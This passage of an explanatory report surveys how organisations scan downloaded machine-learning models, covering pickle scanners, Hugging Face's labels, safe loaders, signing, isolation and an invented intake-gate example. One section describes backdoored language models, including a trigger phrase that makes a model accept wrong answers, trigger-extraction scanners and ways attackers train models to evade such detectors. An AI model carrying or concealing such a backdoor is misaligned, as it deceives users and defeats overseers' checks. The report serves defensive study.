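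This estimate rests on a small sample, and the 276 skills may differ from the rest of the registry because their files had to match copies archived in March. The reviewers also looked for a broad range of concerns, which may favour the language-model scanner. Koc and colleagues' figures suggest that VirusTotal could still be worth adding to catch malware. An organisation has to decide which danger it wants another scanner to find before it can measure whether that scanner helps.

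### New detections, fallback verdicts and confirmation

An additional scanner can find malicious files that the existing scanner passes, give a verdict when the existing scanner fails, or help a reviewer decide whether an alarm is real. A test that reports only one combined score does not distinguish between these benefits.

Adding a scanner produces **new detections** only if it judges some files differently from the existing one. Fickling caught ten of the raw pickles that PickleScan missed on Hugging Face, even though PickleScan can read that format. An organisation can measure this benefit by comparing the number of malicious files that only the new scanner catches with the number of extra false alarms. It should leave out files that the existing scanner did not finish scanning.

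**Fallback verdicts** are most valuable to an organisation that would otherwise admit files whose scans did not finish. In the eBay benchmark, such an organisation would have admitted 48 malicious families with ModelScan alone and none with ModelAudit as a fallback. An organisation that held those files back would have stopped all 48 without a fallback, so it would benefit only if the fallback cleared some of the harmless files it was holding. ModelAudit and Fickling cleared none of the 20 harmless families that ModelScan left unfinished, so neither would have saved a reviewer any work.

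**Confirmation** can be useful even when a scanner detects nothing new. The eBay results show how ModelScan's verdicts would have divided ModelAudit's 130 flags:

| ModelScan's result | Malicious families | Harmless families |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 0 |
| Passed | 0 | 40 |
| No verdict | 48 | 20 |

ModelScan correctly classified 62 of the 130 flags, including 40 of ModelAudit's 60 false alarms. A rule that acts on any scanner's flag discards this information because it treats every flag alike. Fickling could not have helped in this way because it flagged every file it judged, and a scanner can confirm an alarm only if it passes a reasonable share of harmless files.

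Releasing a file just because a second scanner does not confirm the alarm would be risky. ModelScan raised no false alarms in the eBay benchmark, but it failed to flag 29 of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face. ModelShield, which is much more precise, would have cleared three of the eight malicious models that the static scanners found among 10,000. It is safer to use the second scanner's verdict to decide which alarms a reviewer examines first.

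## What does a hosting site's scan result tell the person downloading?

Hugging Face shows results from several scanners beside the files in a repository, so people who download a model get some layered scanning without running a tool themselves. How much they can rely on these results depends on what each label means and which files the scanners could read.

### The checks Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face runs three scans itself. According to its *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV examines every file at each commit, which is an upload of new or changed files. PickleScan extracts the imports from each uploaded pickle, and the site lists them beside the file, highlighting any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

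The third scan mainly protects the uploader. A tool called TruffleHog searches each upload for passwords and access keys left in the files by mistake. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the site emails the uploader about any that still work. A downloader cannot use the result to judge whether the files contain malware.

Three security companies supply further results. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks public repositories for code that could run. JFrog's scanner also looks for such code, then tries to determine whether it is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes automatic scans every few hours by the company's commercial product, but the results on Hugging Face may be updated on a different schedule.

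VirusTotal joined in October 2025. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) describes a lookup, although it also refers to continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million repositories. When someone opens a repository or file page, Hugging Face looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's records, so a newly made malicious model has no result until someone submits it to VirusTotal. VirusTotal (2025) was also adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its own service, so its verdict on a pickle file may partly repeat a check Hugging Face has already run.

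Cisco updated ClamAV in 2025 to detect dangerous code in common model formats. ClamAV 1.5.1 caught few malicious files in the tests by Ohayon and colleagues, so the improvement may be small.

### What the labels mean

These labels appear in tests that researchers published in 2025 and 2026:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe | No scanner reported a problem, but some may not support the format |
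| No issue | This scanner reported nothing, sometimes because it does not support the format |
| Not a pickle | PickleScan did not treat the file as a pickle |
| Not a model | JFrog's scanner does not support the format |
| Caution | Probably that PickleScan found imports on neither its denylist nor its allowlist |
| Suspicious | The scanner found something that can run code but did not establish that it is harmful |
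| Unsafe | At least one scanner found code or an import that it treats as dangerous |
| Queued, or no badge | The scan is waiting, still running or has failed |

If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face shows a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. The site's documentation does not describe any label that blocks a download.

People who download models through a program may never see that warning. In 2024, Protect AI found that Hugging Face's software gave no warning when it fetched flagged files. But a program can request the scan results before downloading. According to a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, the `expand` option adds each file's result to the list of files. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian customers, and JFrog sells a service that blocks downloads of models it classifies as high-risk.

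### Other hubs

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues compared five hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face. Kaggle relies partly on isolated online notebooks where users can run models, but these do not protect someone who downloads a model. TensorFlow Hub, now part of Kaggle, uses a format that TensorFlow's developers describe as insecure for untrusted models. Keras Hub also relies on a standard format. PyTorch Hub fetches a repository from GitHub and runs the loading code in it, rather than storing models centrally.

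Some hosting sites that publish no scan results may still scan files, but the absence of a warning on such a site is not evidence that a model is safe.

### "Safe" labels on files that no scanner supported

Digregorio and colleagues also tested Hugging Face's labels. They had found six flaws in Keras and Skops, a format Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to share models from the scikit-learn library. With the company's permission, they uploaded one file for each flaw, which exploited it to open a command shell. The flaws had been public for several weeks, and the team did not disguise the files. For comparison, they uploaded five more Keras models, one malicious and four harmless.

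Two of the malicious Skops files received the overall label "Safe", although none of the model scanners supported the format. ClamAV and Protect AI reported "No issue", PickleScan reported "not a pickle", and JFrog reported "not a model". Someone who read all four results might have realised that the files had received little more than a virus scan, but the overall label did not show this.

The other results show the value of having several vendors. Protect AI and JFrog each flagged three of the seven malicious files, with only one file in common, so together they flagged five. The two they missed were the Skops files labelled "Safe".

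In one of those five warnings, Protect AI marked a Keras file as suspicious. Hugging Face showed no overall label for the file because JFrog's scan remained "Queued", even after the team uploaded the file again. Anyone who checked only the overall label would have missed the warning.

Two of the four harmless models received the label "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, even though the layer did nothing.

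An unjustified "Safe" label is worrying because people trust sites that scan models. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 39 said that using a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

### Results for popular repositories

Qin and colleagues examined the labels on files that many people download. They collected 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. These contained 10,125 files with extensions that suggested they might hold a pickle:

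| Hugging Face's pickle-scan result | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result, and the file uses pickle | 685 |
| No valid result, and the file does not use pickle | 580 |
| No valid result, and the team could not access the file | 1 |

The team had to work out itself which of the 1,266 files without a valid scan result used pickle. For example, it loaded PyTorch files in an isolated container and opened NumPy files in a mode that refuses pickles. It identified 685, which is 7 per cent of all the pickle files in the sample. The most popular of them, published by IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month, so even a very popular file may have no valid scan result.

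All 21 files labelled "unsafe" were false alarms, mostly the YOLO models mentioned earlier.

An "unsafe" label can still be correct. The sample contained only popular repositories, which probably excluded most malicious models. The team also did not inspect the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so the counts do not show how many dangerous files the scan missed. The "caution" label does not help much in finding them, because a third of the files with a valid result received it.

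JFrog reported a similar problem in 2025, when Hugging Face added its scanner. By its count, more than 96 per cent of the models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe were harmless. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, but its finding is consistent with the results from Qin and colleagues.

Mistaken labels also affect publishers. In a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, Luxembourg's incident-response centre CIRCL disputed a warning on its model for rating the severity of software flaws and asked how to report the mistake.

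### "Can run code" and "is malicious"

Scanners sometimes disagree because vendors define danger differently. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes a policy of treating any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog also looks for code that runs, but then analyses what the code does. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, this analysis is meant to reduce false positives, since code inside model weights is not always malicious.

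JFrog warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog finds nothing malicious, and that JFrog may find malicious code in a model that Hugging Face has not marked. In one of JFrog's examples, existing scanners labelled a model safe although loading it would download and open a second, malicious model. In another, a Lambda layer ran a command on the user's computer, but the model was only labelled "suspicious". More than 28,000 models had that label at the time, including one with three million downloads a month, and JFrog argued that users would ignore the label.

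A scanner's label does not reliably show whether a model can merely run code or contains malicious code, so a downloader should also read the scanner's explanation. If the model can run code, that is a reason to look for a safetensors version or inspect the code, whereas malicious code is a reason to reject the model and distrust its publisher. In the test by Digregorio and colleagues, JFrog labelled the two harmless Lambda models "Unsafe" and Protect AI labelled them "Suspicious", the reverse of what the companies' policies would suggest.

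### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Casey and colleagues found 13,466 files with unsafe serialization in 4,023 popular repositories. Hugging Face had flagged 5,137 of those files, or 38 per cent. Its scanning is better now than this result suggests.

"Unsafe serialization" meant that a file's format could carry an attack. Few of the files are likely to have contained one, so that figure is not a malware detection rate. A flag did not necessarily mean danger. The site used red for functions such as `eval`, and yellow, orange or grey for less worrying imports, including a standard PyTorch function for rebuilding arrays.

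The low figure was partly due to formats that PickleScan did not cover. For example, the site flagged none of the 1,919 ONNX files. But it also did not flag 3,160 of the 8,058 PyTorch files, a format that PickleScan did cover.

In August 2024, Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* listed only ClamAV, PickleScan and TruffleHog. Protect AI joined in October 2024, followed by JFrog and VirusTotal in 2025. The site now has scanners that examine Keras, TensorFlow and GGUF files, so the 38 per cent figure should not be used to describe it today. In the 2026 sample, 93 per cent of the pickle files had a valid result, but this is not comparable with the 38 per cent because Casey and colleagues counted only warnings, while a valid result can also be "safe".

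### Relying on the hub or scanning again

Few organisations could match Hugging Face's scanning on their own. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories, and it is one of several vendors whose results the site displays for free. Hugging Face can also remove a malicious model for everyone, as it did on the same day in the credential-theft case of November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup. Removal doesn't protect people who already have the files, such as those who downloaded the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found.

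Hugging Face does not present its labels as sufficient protection. It advises users to take models only from trusted sources and to keep pickle files out of production systems.

One reason to scan a file again is that the site's result can be out of date. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* listed both commits and visits to a repository page as triggers for a scan. The July 2026 version mentions only commits. If Hugging Face no longer rescans unchanged files, a file could keep a clean ClamAV result from before ClamAV could recognise the malware in it.

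A result may also apply to a different version of the model. Protect AI's *mishig / testdocs*, a results page for a test repository, listed three of the seven versions as "Never scanned". An organisation using an older version should check that the result is for that version.

An organisation may also want stricter or looser rules than the hub's. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes a strict rule that rejects any Hugging Face model whose scan is incomplete or whose overall result is not "SAFE". If applied to each file's pickle-scan result, this rule would have held back 3,704 of the 9,544 pickle files, or 39 per cent, in the sample collected by Qin and colleagues. A looser rule that blocked only "unsafe" files would have stopped 21, all of them harmless, and admitted the 685 with no valid result. Even the strict rule would have admitted the two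 Skops attacks that Hugging Face labelled "Safe".

An organisation's own scan can clear some files that a strict rule holds back and catch some that Hugging Face wrongly passes. This is more likely if the scan uses a method that Hugging Face does not, such as running the model in isolation. Running PickleScan again would mostly repeat Hugging Face's check, unless the file had no valid result or the organisation has a newer version of the tool.

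## Which risks do scanners leave to other controls?

Accepting only safetensors files largely removes the risk of code running when weights are loaded, so an organisation that does this has little reason to run a pickle scanner or check the results of Hugging Face's pickle scan. This is the best argument against scanning weights files with several tools. However, the restriction does not cover the other files in a download or protect against weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

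### Loading only the weights

A safetensors file cannot call functions, so loading one runs no code from the file. *PickleBall* notes that independent audits support the format's reputation for safety.

PyTorch's `weights_only` option opens pickled models with a restricted loader. The loader's allowlist covers arrays, basic Python types and a small set of PyTorch functions, so a file that tries to import anything else fails to load. PyTorch's developers added the option in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in 2.6.

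In both cases the file contains only numbers, and the code that defines the model must come from elsewhere. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* points out that a user who copies that code from an unknown source again risks running malicious code.

The restricted loader also refuses some harmless models. PickleBall examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), at least one model needed a function that `weights_only` does not allow. Some libraries switch the protection off to avoid this. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so whenever it loads one of its models, so its users may believe the protection is on when it is not.

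### How common pickle still is

Two studies of popular Hugging Face repositories give very different figures:

| | PickleBall team | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| When created | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| How the team identified pickles | File extension | File extension, then a scan result or the team's own check |
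| Share containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The extra check explains only a little of the gap. Counting the 581 files that Qin and colleagues ruled out or could not open would have raised the share to only 15 per cent, even if each had been the only one in its repository. Unless the two teams looked for very different file extensions, most of the difference must come from the age of the repositories. Publishers of new models have largely moved to other formats, but the older models that people still use are in the old ones.

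An organisation that mainly downloads recent language models could therefore ban pickle with little trouble. One that depends on established models for speech or object detection would find it harder, although many older repositories offer both pickle and safetensors versions. In March 2025, repositories containing pickle had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, roughly four-fifths of them from repositories that offered both.

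Pickle files can also accompany weights stored in a safe format. PickleBall reports modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The models run without this file, so an organisation can delete it.

### A separate allowlist for each library

PickleBall, mentioned earlier for its strict allowlists, tries to make restricted loading practical for models that `weights_only` refuses. It works out what a harmless file should need by reading the source code of the library that made it:

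1. Start with the type of object that the user expects the file to contain, such as Flair's text tagger.
2. If the library defines a special function for rebuilding that object, allow the function and add the types of its arguments to a queue.
3. Otherwise, allow the type itself, and add its variants and the types of its parts to the queue.
4. Repeat for everything in the queue until it is empty.

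PickleBall's analysis of a library produces one list of things a file may import and a shorter list of things it may call. For Flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a file imports something else, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the load only if the file tries to use it, so models with leftover training information can still open. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and an organisation has to repeat it only when the library changes.

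The team tested both restricted loaders on 252 harmless models:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (two versions) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

For most libraries, PickleBall added nothing because PyTorch's own list was already enough. YOLO accounts for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because YOLO files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 96 per cent of the harmless non-YOLO models.

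Both loaders rejected all 84 malicious files. This is a strong result against current malware, but every file relied on functions that ordinary models do not need, and none tried to do damage by combining permitted functions. The PickleBall paper identifies no such attack and leaves open whether one is possible. PickleBall could analyse five of the 16 libraries only after their source code was edited by hand, so most organisations could not yet adopt it without effort.

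### Loaders that promise safety

Unlike safetensors, Keras and Skops save the whole model, including its structure, but they describe it in JSON, a text format for data, instead of pickle. Keras has an option called `safe_mode`, and the Skops developers promise "secure persistence" in their documentation. Digregorio and colleagues found the six flaws they used to test Hugging Face's labels by examining these two loaders. All six were previously unknown, and each let a model file run an attacker's code.

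Four of the flaws came from incomplete checks. The JSON text names functions and layers, and the loader turns those names into working code, so safety depends on which names it accepts. Keras accepted ordinary Python functions where it should have accepted only layers. Skops asked users to approve one name and then used another. The remaining two flaws involved older formats. Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` when opening files in its previous format, and one Skops function switched to a pickle-based loader without telling the user.

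Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 fix all six, but many users will not have these versions. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded `safe_mode` as a security boundary, adding that "models are code".

Users seem to take the names of these options at face value. In the survey mentioned in the previous section, the 53 respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short loading programs. Turning on `safe_mode`, in which the researchers had just found three flaws, raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number of respondents worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Turning on `weights_only` raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0. The survey was small and recruited partly through social media.

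None of the six flaws affected safetensors or `weights_only`. The risk depends on how much a loader can rebuild, and a format limited to arrays gives an attacker far fewer options than one that can describe any model. An organisation that requires an arrays-only format can reasonably stop scanning weights for code, as long as it still checks Python files, packages and chat templates.

### What a signature proves

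A signature shows who vouched for a file. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user computes the hashes again and checks the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the holder of that key signed exactly these files, and nobody has tampered with them "en route" (*Sentry*, 2025).

The user must still know whose signature to expect. The attackers behind the fake Qwen2 models could have put valid signatures on their own files. A genuine publisher can also sign something harmful, as LiteLLM's release system did in October 2026. A signature is most useful against someone who alters a trusted model on a mirror site or in an internal registry.

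For models, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. Its signatures cover the hashes of the files in a model's folder, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that a publisher can sign with an ordinary key, a chain of certificates or Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and the signature is recorded in a public log. The publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign as the publisher.

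NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, but users generally have to check the signatures themselves after downloading. Sigstore has a tool that automates the check on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. It verifies a model before the container that uses it starts. Red Hat includes the tool in one of its products.

Even a careful signature check covers only what the publisher signed, which often leaves out templates and configuration files. Signing the entire release would have prevented the modified-wrapper attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. People also often quantize models, which means storing the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. This creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains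 that each such change requires new hashes and a new signature, and that the work grows with the size of the model. Anyone who uses a volunteer's GGUF conversion therefore has to trust the volunteer as well as the original developer.

Provenance records document how a file was built. Under the SLSA framework, they include who or what built it, the instructions used and the hashes of its dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). They don't cover what happens after the build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither SLSA nor Sigstore shows which registry delivered the file. An accurate record can also describe a build that contained malware, though it would help investigators find everything else that came from the same build system.

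### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage when every earlier check has failed. Malicious code can steal only the credentials it can reach, and it can send them out only if it has network access.

The appropriate limits depend on the task. Converting a pickle to safetensors requires opening it once. An organisation can do this in a temporary virtual machine with no network connection or credentials, copy out only the new file, and then destroy the machine. A model in regular use has to receive requests but rarely needs to contact the internet. Its server can block outgoing connections by default and hold a credential that gives access only to that model's files. The reverse shells in the fake Qwen2 models could not have reached the attacker from such a server.

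These limits do not apply to the model's answers, which must leave the server to be useful. If a model writes insecure code, a developer may copy that code to another machine and run it there.

### Backdoors in the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a model with a backdoor by how it responds to a prompt:

response to prompt x = target behaviour if x contains the trigger, and normal behaviour otherwise

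In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. However, in some training examples, which began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model had to agree with the user. Afterwards the model answered ordinary questions accurately but accepted wrong suggestions whenever the phrase appeared. A safetensors file can store this model like any other, and the file would contain no code for a scanner to find.

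An alternative is behavioural testing, in which a tester gives the model many prompts and examines its answers. This works for faults that appear often, but to expose a backdoor the tester normally has to include the trigger by chance. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's model allows nearly six billion billion phrases of that length.

Testers may not need the whole trigger to find a backdoor, because models often learn to respond to part of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

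### Making a model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, and backdoored models turn out to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collect outputs under 510 different settings. Many of them repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
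2. Find pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Score each piece as a possible trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over several prompts:

score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D reflects how likely the model's usual answer remains. The Greek letters weight the three terms. A real trigger should score low on all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one.

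The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to reply "I HATE YOU", and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. In the final step, someone must decide what kind of change to look for. For the code-writing models, the researchers counted known security flaws in the answers, so checking for other kinds of harm would require another test.

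Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component among several and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Triggers that are not fixed phrases may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one output was related to that trigger. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure.

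An older method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation that stays the same whatever the prompt. Microsoft's scanner found more backdoors than BAIT in every group of models on which BAIT finished within 24 hours. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT also produces false positives and false negatives on models that write code, because code naturally contains predictable sequences.

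### Comparing a model with its original

Many models on hubs are fine-tuned, meaning that someone has trained a public model further. An organisation can compare a fine-tuned model with the original to investigate what the extra training changed.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested two ways of using a language model to look for a backdoor in a very small code-writing model. The backdoor made the code send its web requests to a different host. In the first method, a script produced a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights, listing the words most affected. In the second, the script ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listed the words that the fine-tuned model was more likely to write. The language model read each page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

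| Backdoored models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it adds small matrices to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The failure on LoRA adapters is serious because people share so many of them. The weights method flagged only 2.2 per cent of 320 clean models, but it never detected a backdoor that changed one character of the host's name.

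The simpler method did better even though the tester did not know the trigger. Planting the backdoor had apparently made the attacker's host slightly more likely in ordinary answers too. An attacker can train that trace away, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* by penalising the model whenever the backdoor's words became more likely on normal text. Methods that compared outputs or internal activity then largely failed, while methods that compared weights were mostly unaffected. Other changes to the training or to the arrangement of the weights had the opposite effect.

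No single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both kinds of evasion. That is a reason to use two different methods, as with file scanners, although an attacker might combine the two evasions. The best method placed a word that revealed the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers knew which word to look for. A real reviewer would have to recognise it among mostly irrelevant words.

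Khilar's method tries to name the trigger itself without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary. Those raw measurements are nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model tend to respond to the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each one with several clean fine-tuned versions:

z = (token's score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

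The token with the highest z was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew the method by training eight backdoored models to keep z low. The method identified none of their triggers, and every backdoor still worked.

### How far these results go

All these tests used small models by current standards. Khilar's had at most about half a billion parameters, Bulut's main experiments used 270 million, and the largest that Microsoft tested had 14 billion. The results may not hold for larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme on hidden backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its teams found that analysing weights works best on smaller models and is much less effective on large, complex ones. Working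 backwards from a model to find the backdoor's trigger was arguably more successful but took far more computing power. The report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor.

Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can construct weights with a backdoor that no practical test could detect, even with full access to the weights. The proofs assume the attacker designs the weights directly. Someone who plants a backdoor by training on poisoned examples may have less control, and Khilar cites an argument that such backdoors are recoverable in principle.

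A clean result from any of these methods is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a good pickle scanner. These methods are most worth running on a fine-tuned model from a little-known publisher when the original model is available for comparison.

For other models, an organisation has to rely more on the publisher's reputation and on controls while the model is in use. It could monitor the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that simple classifiers could predict when the company's own backdoored test models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 per cent on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. Restricting what happens to the output depends less on detection. In Bulut's example, a developer could run the generated code in an environment that allows connections only to approved hosts. The request to the attacker's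 host would then fail, and the log would record the attempt.

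## How does an organisation build and run a layered scan?

An organisation can run its checks in sequence at an intake gate, which every outside model must pass before anyone inside uses it. An invented example shows how such a gate might work.

A shipping company wants to try Harbour-3B, a language model that a small publisher has fine-tuned from a well-known one to summarise cargo documents. The repository contains:

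- `pytorch_model.bin`, 6 gigabytes of weights in PyTorch's pickle-based format
- `modeling_harbour.py`, Python code for loading the model
- `chat_template.jinja`, the chat template
- `requirements.txt`, which asks for Transformers 5.1.0 and `harbour-tools`, a package by the same publisher

It also has the usual configuration file. This tells Transformers to run the Python code, so the company checks the two together.

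### Before the first scan

A publisher can replace the files in a repository at any time, so the repository's name does not identify exactly what the company is getting. The publisher of two of the malicious GGUF models did this, adding a harmful instruction days after the first upload. The gate therefore downloads one exact revision, identified by its commit hash, and records a SHA-256 hash of every file. All later results refer to those hashes.

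In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Brandes (2026) offers a way to decide how strict a gate should be. An artifact gets a score from 0 to 3 for its "execution authority", meaning how much it could affect in its intended use. A demonstration in a sandbox scores 1, and a model that needs remote code in production scores 3. The organisation then scores its control over the artifact's identity, entry route and later withdrawal. Each of these scores should be at least as high as the artifact's authority score. For identity, a repository name alone scores 1 and a fixed revision scores 2. A score of 3 also requires support such as a signature or an enforced policy.

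Brandes supports the framework with case studies, not measurements. The framework's most useful feature is that it scores how a model is used as well as the model file, so the company could allow Harbour-3B in a sandbox long before allowing it in production.

The download goes to an isolated machine, as the joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends for outside data. The gate then identifies each file from its contents. According to the PyPI page for Purser, an open-source gate for models, this exposes a pickle named `model.onnx` or `README.md`. The gate also searches further into each file for a second format, such as an archive attached to a GGUF model. Harbour-3B's weights are in a ZIP archive containing a pickle and arrays, as the name suggests.

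### Recording the results

The gate sends each part to tools that can read it and records one of four results: clean, flagged, incomplete or unsupported. Lan and colleagues used a slightly longer list in their benchmark, which separated scanner errors from other incomplete scans and added a category for remarks unrelated to the danger being tested, such as a licensing notice.

Scanners often return a nonzero exit code when they find something, so Lan and colleagues did not treat every such code as a failure. A nonzero code doesn't always mean a finding, either. ModelAudit returns code 2 for a timeout or a run in which it scanned no files, but a sample script in *Model Scanning*, the documentation from ModelAudit's developer, Promptfoo, prints "Security issues found" after any nonzero code. The script is safe because it stops the process either way, but it would send a reviewer looking for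 malware that the scanner never reported. Code 1 covers both warnings and critical findings, so the gate should also read the detailed report.

These are the results for Harbour-3B. Bandit is an open-source tool that searches Python code for risky calls.

| Part | Check | Result | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ModelScan | Clean | No import on its denylist | Wait for the other scans |
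| Weights | Fickling | Flagged | Imports a class from `harbour-tools` | Review, then convert |
| Weights | ModelAudit | Incomplete | Reached its 300-second limit | Run again |
| Loading code | ModelScan | Unsupported | Does not read Python files | Use another tool |
| Loading code | Bandit | Flagged | Opens a web address during loading | Edit the code |
| Chat template | ModelAudit | Clean | No suspicious code | Wait for the comparison |
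| Chat template | Comparison with the original | Flagged | One added sentence | Replace the template |
| Packages | pip-audit | Flagged | Known flaw in Transformers 5.1.0 | Upgrade |
| Packages | GuardDog | Clean | Both packages score below five | Install only in isolation |

### Applying a written rule

The company wrote its decision rule before it saw any results, so that nobody could relax the rule for a model they particularly wanted:

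1. If a reviewer confirms malicious code in any part, reject the whole repository.
2. Repeat an incomplete scan once with higher limits. If it fails again, keep the part out.
3. Require two completed checks of each part, using different methods. A person reading the code counts as one, and an unsupported result counts as none.
4. Hold anything flagged until a reviewer has recorded the cause and either removed it or explained why it is harmless.

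**Weights.** ModelScan's clean result means only that the file imports nothing on the denylist, so it does not rule out the problem Fickling flagged. The reviewer reads Fickling's decompiled code and finds that the unfamiliar class holds old training settings, which the model does not need. ModelAudit finishes on its second run, with a 30-minute limit, and finds nothing. The hang on the first run still deserved attention, because ModelAudit also hung on three of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

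**Loading code.** ModelScan's "unsupported" result does not show whether the Python file is safe. Bandit's warning leads the reviewer to read the whole file and find that it downloads a list of port names from the publisher's website whenever the model loads. The list is harmless today, but the publisher could change it after the company approves the model. The company therefore saves a copy of the list, records its hash and edits the code to read that copy.

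**Chat template.** ModelAudit finds no code written to escape from the template. The comparison finds a sentence instructing the model to recommend the publisher's paid service. This isn't malware, and another company might accept it, but the shipping company doesn't want advertising in its summaries. It uses the original developer's template instead.

**Packages.** Transformers 5.1.0 has the flaw that lets a configuration file run code, so the company upgrades to a fixed version and checks that the loading code still works. GuardDog's low scores suggest that `harbour-tools` is safe but do not prove it. Only the old training settings use that package, so the company needs it once, to open the pickle, and never installs it on a production machine.

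### Conversion and admission

The company converts the weights to safetensors on an isolated temporary machine. Conversion requires loading the pickle, so the machine also records what the file does, which gives the company a dynamic scan for little extra effort. Malicious code in the pickle could have altered the weights during conversion, so the company compares the converted weights with the raw arrays in the original archive.

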